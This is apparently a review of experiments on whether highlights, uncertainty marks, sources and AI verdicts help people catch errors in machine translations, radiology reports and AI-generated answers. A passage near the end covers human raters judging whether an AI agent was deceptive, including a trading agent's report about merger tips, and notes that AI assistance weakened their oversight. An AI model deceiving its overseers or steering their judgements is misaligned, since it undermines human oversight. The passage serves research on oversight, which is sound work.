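When highlights fail to help, their poor quality may be the only reason. To test this, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, March 2025) included highlights made by people. The study involved 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Twenty-four of them corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts. Six others had corrected the same texts beforehand to supply the human highlights, and the remaining twelve judged the results.

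Each of the 24 worked under one of four conditions:

- **No highlights.**
- **Consensus highlights**, on text that at least two of three other professionals had changed.
- **Detector highlights**, from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked in translations.
- **Uncertainty highlights**, on words whose probability varied most when the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts of it switched off.

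This left only three translators per condition in each language, so one unusual person could shift a result a good deal.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Editing time depended much more on the translator and the sentence than on the highlights. A statistical model that included both translator and sentence explained 93% of the variation in editing time, compared with 41% for a model without them. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights made the Italian translators significantly faster, but the coefficients in their model of editing time seem to show that highlights slowed them down.

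The kind of text mattered more. Sarti and colleagues compared translators' work with highlights to the same translators' later work without them. On medical texts, two thirds were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster, some three times as fast. Translators may stop to look up a highlighted medical term, whereas they can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post. But the later session used only eight documents, which were different from the earlier ones, so some of the change in speed may be due to the texts.

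### Did the highlights find problems or suggest them?

The Italian translators edited more with highlights, changing 12–16% of the characters, compared with 5% without them. The Dutch translators edited less with highlights, changing 9–11%, compared with 14% without them.

A translator may change highlighted text because it is wrong or because the highlight suggests that it is. To separate these, Sarti and colleagues checked whether translators who hadn't seen any highlights also changed the text that each set of highlights marked. Text that both groups changed probably had a real problem, while the highlight probably prompted any edit made only by translators who saw it.

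The table shows the share of characters that translators changed. "Seen" means the translators had the highlights, and "unseen" means they worked on the same text without them. The figures for text outside highlights are calculated from the ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

| Language and highlights | Inside, seen | Inside, unseen | Outside, seen | Outside, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
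| Italian, detector | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Dutch, consensus | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, detector | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |

All three kinds of highlight were better than chance at marking text that translators would change. Translators who hadn't seen the highlights changed 11–18% of the highlighted text in Italian and 22–28% in Dutch, compared with 6% and 16% of randomly chosen words.

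In Italian, translators who saw the highlights edited the highlighted text about twice as much as those who didn't, but the proportional increase was even larger in the rest of the text. The highlights may have made translators more critical of the whole text, or the three people without highlights may just have been light editors. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences could explain the contrast with Dutch, but with groups this small, individual habits are at least as likely to be the reason.

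In Dutch, highlights hardly changed how much of the highlighted text people edited, but people edited much less of the remaining text. A fall from u to m in the break-even model would look like this. The drop in editing could also be a benefit, if the missing edits were unnecessary.

The errors left in the finished translations help decide between these readings. Other professionals marked errors in a sample of 148 segments (roughly, sentences) before and after editing. The table gives the average number of errors per translator.

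| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, before editing | 150 | 134 |
| Edited with no highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with consensus highlights | 44 | 120 |
| Edited with detector highlights | 99 | 134 |
| Edited with uncertainty highlights | 119 | 84 |

No kind of highlight did better than no highlights in both Italian and Dutch. Consensus highlights cut the remaining errors by more than half in Italian, but Dutch translators who used them left more errors than those without highlights. With detector highlights, the Dutch translations had as many errors after editing as before. Many of these were minor complaints about style, where translators' tastes differ, but there were also more major errors than without highlights (30 compared with 24). So, at least in these two Dutch groups, the drop in editing doesn't seem to come only from skipping needless edits.

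### Errors with a known answer

Planted errors make a better test because they are clearly errors rather than matters of taste. Before producing any highlights, Sarti and colleagues added 13 serious errors to the translations, for example by removing a "not", swapping numbers or corrupting acronyms. Translators without highlights fixed 44% of them. Those with detector or uncertainty highlights fixed 60%, and those with consensus highlights fixed 63%. Sarti and colleagues describe the gain as 16–20%, meaning percentage points, so highlights led translators to fix over a third more of these errors.

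The results for individual errors show where the gain came from. The next table groups them by whether the trained detector had highlighted them.

| Detector highlighted the error in | Number of errors | Fixed with no highlights | Fixed with detector highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages | 6 | 61% | 78% |
| One language | 4 | 21% | 52% |
| Neither language | 3 | 39% | 36% |

Translators with the detector's highlights fixed many more of the errors it had found in at least one language than translators without highlights did, and about as many of those it had missed in both. But the detector failed to mark one phrase that the researchers had added to a text. All six translators without highlights removed the phrase, compared with only three of the six who had the detector's highlights. The break-even model describes this kind of loss, though one phrase and twelve translators can't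 show how common it is.

The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, but translators fixed only 60% of them. For these errors, u was therefore 0.44 and h was 0.60. Since the highlights missed nothing, better recall could not have raised the gain above 16 points. A larger gain would have required translators to correct more of the errors that were highlighted.

Most of the translators thought the highlights, including the consensus highlights, were reasonably accurate but not useful for improving speed or quality. Most also said the highlights hadn't influenced their edits or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results on planted errors suggest the highlights did help them find such errors. People rarely know what they would have overlooked, so the translators' opinions are weak evidence on whether highlights help catch errors. Their opinions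 still matter to developers, because translators who find highlights distracting will turn them off.

### Why didn't better highlights help more?

Sarti and colleagues conclude that improving the accuracy of highlights may not be enough to make them useful. An earlier study of translation into German, which they cite, found no time savings and blamed inaccurate highlights. If highlights from fellow professionals are also disappointing, inaccuracy can't be the whole explanation.

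But the consensus highlights covered only about two thirds of the planted errors, and they matched other translators' preferences poorly. Of the text that translators without highlights changed, 55% in Italian and 40% in Dutch lay inside the consensus highlights. Professional translators, like annotators marking false words, often disagree about which words need changing, so highlights based on three people's edits will miss much of what a fourth would change and mark much that the fourth would leave alone.

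A highlight also doesn't explain what is wrong. One of the medical texts contained a corrupted acronym that no translator working without highlights fixed. Uncertainty highlights marked it in both languages, but only two of the six translators who had them fixed it. Similarly, some programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues could see that a token was doubtful but didn't know whether to delete it, change it or add something.

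A translator has to compare every sentence with the original anyway, which limits how much time highlights can save. Several said they ignored the highlights and checked each sentence because the highlights had missed errors. Across the four conditions, translators agreed on 73% of the characters they edited, although the sets of highlights overlapped by only 15–39%, so most of their edits evidently came from their own reading. Highlights are potentially more useful to someone who would otherwise read only part of a text, but that person is also more likely to skip whatever the tool leaves unmarked.

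The accuracy of the highlights may still matter more than this study can show. The largest improvement in any group came from the consensus highlights in Italian, and three translators per group are too few to rule out a moderate benefit in the other groups.

### Radiologists correcting their reports

The largest improvement in professional work comes from a hospital in Wuhan. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that detects mistakes in radiology reports, such as a wrong word, the wrong side of the body or the wrong unit. When a radiologist submits a report, the tool checks it within seconds. If it finds errors, it opens a window that shows them in colour, with a suggested correction for each. The share of reports containing an error fell from 4.19% in the year before the hospital introduced the tool to 0.85% in the following 16 months.

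The task was easier than finding hallucinations. Radiologists had written the reports themselves, and nearly all the errors were wrong characters, which are common in Chinese because many words sound alike. In one example, "upper lobe" of the left lung became "business". A radiologist can see at once that such a word is wrong and what it should be. The detector was also accurate, with 86% recall and 88% precision in a sample that experts had checked.

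The fall in the error rate is less certain than it looks, because Pan and colleagues compared two periods instead of giving the tool to randomly chosen radiologists. Some radiologists said the alerts had taught them to avoid such errors, so part of the fall may come from better writing. The study covered more than 1.4 million reports, too many to check by hand, so the rates apparently come from the detector. Errors it can't recognise would then be missing from both figures, and correcting whatever it flagged would lower the measured rate almost automatically. When experts checked 1,000 of the earlier reports, they found 506 errors, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 4.19% unless the sample was unusually rich in errors.

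Still, showing the alerts late could help. The radiologist finishes the report before seeing any marks, so unmarked text has already had a normal reading. With the invented numbers from the break-even model, an editor who first reads without marks catches 50% of the errors. If the detector then marks 70% of the remaining errors and the editor fixes 80% of those, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 78%. If the same marks are shown from the start, the total is 65%. The advantage shrinks if people read less carefully because they know a check will follow.

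Radiologists miss many textual errors when they work unaided. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave three radiologists 300 reports that all contained errors, such as a diagnosis that contradicted the description above it. The radiologists found and correctly classified 45–67% of the errors, spending about a minute on each report. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, found and correctly classified 96%, taking about six seconds per report. The radiologists' scores somewhat understate how many errors they noticed, because an error they put in the wrong category counted as a miss.

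Qwen3 was also run on the full set of 95,582 reports, of which 4.6% contained errors. It flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were correct. That accuracy should exceed any plausible break-even threshold. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure what radiologists corrected after seeing the flags, so the benefit in practice is still a prediction.

### Clinicians working with AI-written text

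Clinicians now also check text written by language models, where the errors are more like the ones hallucination detectors look for. They catch some of these errors without help. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in. A highlight could have helped only that physician, although one invented procedure is weak evidence about subtler errors.

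Errors in advice may be harder to resist. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. That half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI. This leaves room for highlights to help, but the trial did not test them.

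Other clinical tools link statements to their sources instead of marking doubtful ones. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff at Duke University's health system complete ten tasks each, such as summarising a patient's history for a cancer meeting. The staff did half the tasks with Scout, which searches the patient's records and writes an answer with a citation for each claim, and the other half by searching the records themselves. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes, and senior physicians who didn't know which method had produced each answer found no meaningful loss of accuracy. The trial compared using an AI system with not using one, so its results don't separate the effect of the citations from that of the AI's draft.

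*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a similar link between each sentence and its source with 46 clinicians. The clinicians rated it highly for ease of use, but the study didn't measure how many errors they found.

A direct test would give clinicians the same AI-written notes with and without error highlights, and count the errors they fixed and the correct statements they changed. None of these clinical studies did that, and there seem to be no comparable trials with lawyers. The Duke study suggests that false alarms could be an obstacle. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the claims in Scout's answers with the patients' records. People who reviewed a sample found that the records supported most of the claims GPT-4.1 had flagged as errors. If Scout had shown those flags as highlights,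 most of the highlighted statements clinicians checked would have been correct.

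## Do highlights help readers decide what to believe?

An ordinary reader only has to decide whether to believe an AI-generated answer, not correct it. Useful marks would lead readers to reject more false statements without making them doubt more true ones. Some experiments with non-experts have measured this, while others only asked people which marks they liked or how much they trusted the answer. The translators in the last section showed that such opinions are a poor substitute for measuring how well people judge the text.

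### Marks on words, steps or whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it matters how much text each mark covers. They gave 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o mini. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Nearly all the participants had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Before deciding, they could follow links in the answer or search the web. Each person saw one of four displays, with 48 people per display:

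- **No marks.**
- **Words.** The less probable the model had found a word, the redder its background. Readers could set a threshold to hide the paler marks.
- **Reasoning steps.** A diagram linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with a level of uncertainty that the model itself had reported.
- **Whole answer.** A bar showed a single level of uncertainty, also reported by the model.

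| | No marks | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all questions | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

No display made people significantly more or less accurate. Word marks made them agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

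In everyday use, where most answers are right, the same change would raise people's scores without showing that they had become better at spotting errors. If nine answers in ten were right and people agreed at the rates in the table, they would answer 84% of questions correctly with word marks and 79% without. Someone who agreed with every answer would score 90% without spotting any errors.

People who saw the step diagram checked less than the group without marks. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%, and clicked links on 32%, compared with 56%. The paper also gives lower figures for the diagram group's clicks, so the size of that drop is uncertain. People in the diagram group agreed with the AI about as often as those in the group without marks, but were less confident in their own answers.

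The amount of text each mark covers may not explain these effects, because the signal and the display also differed. The word marks used the model's probabilities and appeared as shading, while the other two used the model's self-reports and appeared as a diagram or a bar. The diagram also sorted the answer into arguments for and against, which some readers may have found a convenient summary. One person who didn't check anything explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

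Villavicencio and colleagues changed all three things on purpose, arguing that each unit needs its own method and that using one method for all of them would be unrealistic. The study is therefore a fair comparison of three products but a weak test of the unit's effect. A cleaner test would average the same word probabilities over words, steps or whole answers and show the results in the same red shading.

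The increase in agreement is also only modestly certain. It met the usual 5% standard for significance, but the study tested many outcomes, and some will meet that standard by chance. The marks were probably poor, since word probabilities are a weak guide to factual errors.

### Highlights that show support

Some highlights mark supported text rather than text that may be wrong. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models tag the key facts in a question, then tag the same facts where the answer uses them. If a problem says a shop sold 12 boxes, "12 boxes" has the same colour in the problem and the solution.

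In one study, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
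| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made students faster but also more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28%. Their scores varied so much that the improvement on right answers could easily be due to chance, but the increase in wrong answers accepted is probably too large to be.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that most real answers are right, so highlights could still improve accuracy overall. By their figures, highlights do so when more than about 75% of answers are right. With 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, students would judge 81 or 82 correctly with highlights and 78 without. But with highlights they would also accept four or five of the wrong answers instead of about three, which makes highlights a poor choice for someone whose job is to catch errors.

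A matching colour shows that a fact came from the question, but not that the model used it properly. The model can copy every number correctly and then add two numbers it should have multiplied. These results are a reason to be careful with marks that reassure readers, but they don't show that marks on suspected errors would mislead people in the same way.

Links to sources can also give people false reassurance. In an experiment with 4,927 people, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that links raised trust in AI search answers whether or not the links were valid.

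### Marks that led people to check

The clearest success comes from a shopping task. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the other measurements in green.

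On the first two pairs, the tool was nearly always right and all three groups did well. On the third pair, its first reply often understated the cargo space of one car. 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red marks and 58% of those with red and green.

The marks worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions, mostly when the first reply was wrong. That reply was right for the second pair and wrong for the third. On both pairs, 19 people with plain text put the whole comparison into their first question, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up each time. Among people with marks who put the whole comparison into their first question, 5 of 24 followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third.

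The experiment made checking unusually easy. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the tool the true measurements for every question except the first one about the third pair, so asking again almost always fixed the error. The mistakes also tended to be in numbers to which the model had assigned a low probability. If a tool had repeated the same wrong number with high confidence, it would have marked the number green, and people would have had no reason to ask again.

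In the medical study, checking meant reading web pages on an unfamiliar subject. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right. Highlights can show readers which words to check, but they help only if readers can then work out whether those words are true.

Some of the benefit may also come from warning readers at all, rather than from showing them which words to doubt. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested both highlights of uncertain text and a simple disclaimer. In a number-estimation task, each made people less likely to adopt the AI's figure outright. A disclaimer applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't need a detector to pick out doubtful words.

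### Choosing what to check in a long answer

Long answers pose a different problem because readers don't have time to check everything. *U-Lens*, a tool released in July 2026, marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, ranks them in a side panel, and explains what might be wrong with each. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The 18 participants, all aged 18 to 26, used each display once. They had to check five statements in a biography, a historical account or a scientific explanation before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

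| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Accuracy of the judgements after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the handoff note (0–5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in accuracy. Both displays used the same model to score sentences, so better sentence scores can't explain the advantage. The smaller marks, the ranking or the explanations could explain it, but the study didn't test them separately.

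With U-Lens, about 97% of the passages people checked contained an error, but people reached the right verdict only 72.5% of the time. So in about a quarter of all checks, they must have examined an error without recognising it. The translators had similar trouble with highlighted errors.

Mei and colleagues had no group that saw the text without marks, so the study doesn't show that either display is better than plain text. They also chose answers that weren't close to error-free. With a more accurate writing model, more of the five checks would probably be of true statements.

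### What readers like and trust

People often prefer marks even when no one has shown that they help. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw an answer next to a reliable source, first without marks and then with six kinds of marks. The marks covered either single terms or phrases, and they coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added a numerical score.

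In the first experiment, the researchers wrote an answer about Beyoncé's films and chose its scores by hand, so the marks were close to an answer key. In the second, they planted errors in answers about medicine and human resources. A program then scored each term or phrase by its similarity to the correct version, which a real detector wouldn't have.

In both experiments, people preferred having every phrase coloured. In the first, they also rated these answers as easier to check than plain text (4.74 out of 7, compared with 4.29), but in the second the advantage was too small to be significant. Colouring every term did worse than plain text in the second experiment, perhaps because there were more coloured terms to read.

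Nobody in either experiment had to find an error, so the ratings measure preference and perceived ease. Participants always saw the plain version first and then read the same answer six more times, which could make later versions seem easier to check.

In the first experiment, trust in the system rose from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 when every phrase was coloured, even though the colours showed that about half the answer was false. Do and colleagues suggest that the colours helped people adjust their trust. People who had first thought the answer inaccurate came to trust the system more, while the few who had thought it accurate came to trust it less. But very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, so some of this change would probably have happened without the colours.

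Li and Aral found the opposite effect on trust when people read answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Confidence highlights reduced people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, even when the highlights showed high confidence. The results may differ because people in the IBM experiments could compare the red phrases with a source and see that the marks were right. Neither result shows whether readers believed more of what was true.

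*HILL*, an interface for ChatGPT, marks errors that ChatGPT finds when asked to check its own answer. Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17 people, and 16 agreed that the tool made factual claims easier to check. They also interviewed five people who had watched videos of it. They didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors, and they acknowledge that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

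### Do readers treat unmarked text as approved?

Marks could do harm by making the rest of the answer look safe. Zhang and colleagues, who built the span probe described earlier, warn that a reader may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. The danger is greatest for errors that a model repeats every time, which their probe tends to miss.

Some readers pay less attention to text that isn't marked. One user of U-Lens said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully", and another said there was "no way" they would check a sentence the tool hadn't marked. A third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems in the unmarked text.

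The HILL survey gives weaker support. People were less critical of statements presented as fact by HILL (3.76 out of 7) than of those presented by ordinary ChatGPT (5.12). Leiser and colleagues take this to mean that people trusted the unmarked statements more, but the survey question didn't mention marks. HILL also showed sources and an overall confidence score, either of which could have reassured people.

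It is reasonable to trust unmarked text somewhat more if the detector works at all. In a separate test of HILL on 128 questions, 38 of the answers (30%) were wrong. HILL flagged errors in 24 of these and in 28 of the 90 right answers. Of the 76 answers it left unmarked, 14 (18%) were wrong. Readers would be right to consider unmarked answers a little safer, but they would miss more than a third of the wrong answers if they stopped checking them.

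Skipping unmarked text can also be the best use of limited time. U-Lens users had only five checks, so it was sensible to spend them on the most likely errors. Skipping does harm only if readers would otherwise have caught more errors in the text they skipped. The break-even model in the last section represents this harm as a fall in the share of unmarked errors that people catch, which none of these reader studies measured.

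### Do marks replace checking?

Readers might also treat a score as the result of a check and see no need to check the text themselves. The best evidence for this is that people who saw the step diagram searched less and more often said they had relied on the AI.

People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong and 16% of those where it was right. The group without marks searched on 34% of all questions, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. So most of the searches that the diagram group skipped seem to have been for answers that were right, which would explain why accuracy barely changed. The diagram may have helped people decide when to search, although they still accepted just over half of the wrong answers.

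The results for word marks don't fit this explanation well, because the marks increased agreement without significantly reducing searches or clicks. The shopping experiment contradicts it, since marks led to more checking there. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' study did spend less time on each answer and accept more wrong ones, as one would expect if colours had replaced careful reading. But the highlights in that study were a form of approval, so the result fits the first explanation equally well.

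### How to tell the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict that readers will miss unmarked errors, so counting missed errors can't tell the two explanations apart. They differ in what they predict readers will do with the marked text. Suppose a tool checks the reply about Ada Lovelace, marks the false year 1848, misses the false claim that she married Babbage, and wrongly marks her true birth year, 1815.

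| Statement | If readers treat unmarked text as approved | If marks replace checking |
|---|---|---|
| "1848" (false, marked) | They look it up and reject it | They reject it without looking it up |
| "married Babbage" (false, unmarked) | They accept it without looking it up | They accept it without looking it up |
| "1815" (true, marked) | They look it up and accept it | They reject it without looking it up |

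False alarms, where a true statement is marked, are therefore the most informative case. An experiment would need to include all three kinds of statement, record which ones each reader looked up, and have another group read the same text without marks. Some readers may check some marked statements and simply trust the mark on others, for instance looking up a statement with a faint mark but taking a bright mark as proof that the statement is false.

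None of these studies reports all of that, but two come close. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded searches and clicks and had a group without marks. They could go back and compare the wrong answers whose decisive words were red with those whose decisive words weren't. If word marks increased agreement mainly when the decisive words weren't red, that would support the first explanation. But people gave only one verdict per answer, so the data can't show which statement they were checking.

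With a small change, the shopping experiment could show how readers respond to highlighting mistakes. The researchers would leave some wrong measurements unmarked, colour some right ones red, and use the follow-up questions to see what readers did in each case. Comparing the red-only group with the red-and-green group would also show whether a missing mark reassures people as much as a green one.

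The U-Lens study recorded checks on individual statements, but it had no comparison group that saw the text without marks, and it didn't report how many unmarked errors people missed. The IBM experiments compared marking everything with marking only the doubtful parts, but they collected only ratings.

Wider research has the same gap. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether they act on the answer. All 18 studies they classify examine whether people act on the answer, but only six examine checking and two examine suspicion. A study that measures only whether people act on a false statement can't show whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and still got it wrong.

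### Has any trial shown readers a truth probe?

No published trial seems to have shown readers highlights based on a probe trained on a model's activations to detect false statements. The medical and shopping studies used word probabilities or the model's own reports, HILL used ChatGPT's review of its own answer, and the IBM study used scores the researchers made themselves. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify cover highlights, disclaimers, explanations and sources, but none uses such a probe.

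U-Lens comes closest. Its developers trained a small classifier on 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers. GPT-5.4 had labelled each piece as supported or unsupported, with the help of web searches, so the classifier learned to predict support, as a truth probe does. But its inputs are signals recorded while the model writes, a category that includes token probabilities and entropy. The inputs apparently don't include activations.

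The probes described earlier separate true from false entities much better than word probabilities do, so the disappointing results for marks based on those probabilities may not apply to probes. But a probe's marks could also be more persuasive when they are wrong. A direct trial would give the same answers to three groups of readers. One group would see a probe's marks, another would see the same number of marks placed at random, and the third would see no marks. Comparing the last two groups would show how much of any benefit comes from reminding readers that the answers may contain errors.

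## What should an overseer see besides the mark?

An editor who sees a highlight on "1848" knows which word to doubt, but still has to find out what is wrong with it. The tool could also show a source, an explanation, or a verdict with a confidence score. Any of these could help the editor judge the date, but could also persuade the editor to accept a mistake the tool has made.

### Ten versions of one fact-check

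The most detailed comparison comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether 1,918 individual sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence supplied the answer key.

An AI fact-checker, a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged the same sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied the most relevant quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped badly formatted results, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

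The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters working without help were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, which is known as routing, gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The team chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

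Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI's work could help people with the 280 hard sentences. They compared ten groups, with about 72 raters in each:

- One group had no help.
- One saw the AI's search results, and another saw the search results and the quotations it had selected, which the team called evidence.
- Six saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning (always with its evidence), verdicts and confidence.
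- One saw two opposing write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

Only the evidence display significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The paper's appendix gives the starting figure as 67.3%, which fits the paper's other results better, so the gain may have been six points instead of four. The table shows where the gain came from, and its 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in the same row.

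| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing people evidence helped them judge the sentences that the AI got right and did no harm on those it got wrong, perhaps because a good quotation is still useful when the AI has misread it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also made them significantly worse at judging the sentences that the AI got wrong.

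This overreliance occurred despite warnings in several places on the displays that the information could be misleading. In a separate test, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still relied too much on them, even though the team offered an extra hour's pay for getting at least 80% right.

Evidence also takes time to read. Every kind of help made raters slower. Those who saw only search results were the slowest, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Picking out the useful quotations therefore seems to matter.

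### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, and their majority vote was correct for 84.5%. Combining the majority vote with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the study's best result.

Practice probably explains some of that improvement. The 89.3% for routing without help came from the first round, and raters from the earlier rounds could take part again.

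A later round compared practised raters with and without help at the same time. Individual raters without help got 74.1% of the hard sentences right, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%.

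The evidence display may therefore be most useful to people new to checking. Skilled raters can find good sources themselves, so ready-made quotations help them less. But none of these raters were professional editors, and an editor with a long document might still be glad to search less.

### When a verdict helps

Showing the AI's verdict can improve accuracy where the AI is much better than the people it advises. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each legal requirement for a default judgment, which is a court ruling against a party who hasn't responded to a claim. People working alone were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. With its recommendations, they matched or beat it on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and good advice improved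 their accuracy more than bad advice reduced it.

The table suggests why this is harder after routing. If raters reacted the same way, the reasoning and verdicts would beat evidence alone only on material where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI would be more accurate than the people using either display. Verdicts would therefore be the best choice only in the narrow range between, unless people can resist bad advice better than these raters did.

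In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more signs of overreliance with newer models. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on questions such as whether an AI had been deceptive or a plan was unsafe. One display showed up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. It listed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, to avoid steering people towards the model's top answer.

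Even so, raters who saw the possible answers corrected fewer of the model's errors. Their majority vote was right on 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for the majority vote of three unaided raters. A second kind of help, which split the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers, lowered the share of Gemini 3 Flash's errors that raters corrected from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help made raters more accurate where the model was right.

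In one example, a trading agent told its manager that tips about a merger had played a part in its decision. The message was labeled honest in the answer key, and all three unaided raters judged it honest. All three raters who used the display called the message deceptive, even though the display gave reasons for both answers. They were less confident than the unaided raters, which suggests that they had doubts but followed the model anyway.

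The records don't show that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to the displays at random, so some of the difference may come from the raters. They also didn't test evidence without answers, the display that had worked best at Google DeepMind.

### What this suggests about highlights

A highlight on a suspected error resembles a verdict without reasons. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters only the AI's verdict helped them where the AI was right and didn't make them significantly less accurate where it was wrong. However, their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

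That is weak evidence that a bare verdict is safe. A bare verdict was one of several displays that lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes, but not significantly. The largest of these drops was almost as big as the significant drop for a verdict with a confidence score.

The comparison with highlights is also loose, since no group saw highlights. Raters judged one sentence at a time, so a verdict didn't have to direct their attention. In a long answer, a highlight also affects what people look at first and how they treat the unmarked text. A highlight that gets darker as the detector's score rises is closer to a verdict with a confidence score, which did cause overreliance. This is a reason to test a single shade against several.

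The study also did not include a display with a verdict and quotations but no reasoning, which would have been the closest match to a highlight with its source attached.

### Putting the source within reach

People use evidence more when they don't have to leave the page to find it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on each of eight claims or do more research. For each claim, they could open either of two source documents beside the verdict with a click. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, people followed only 10–28% of the links.

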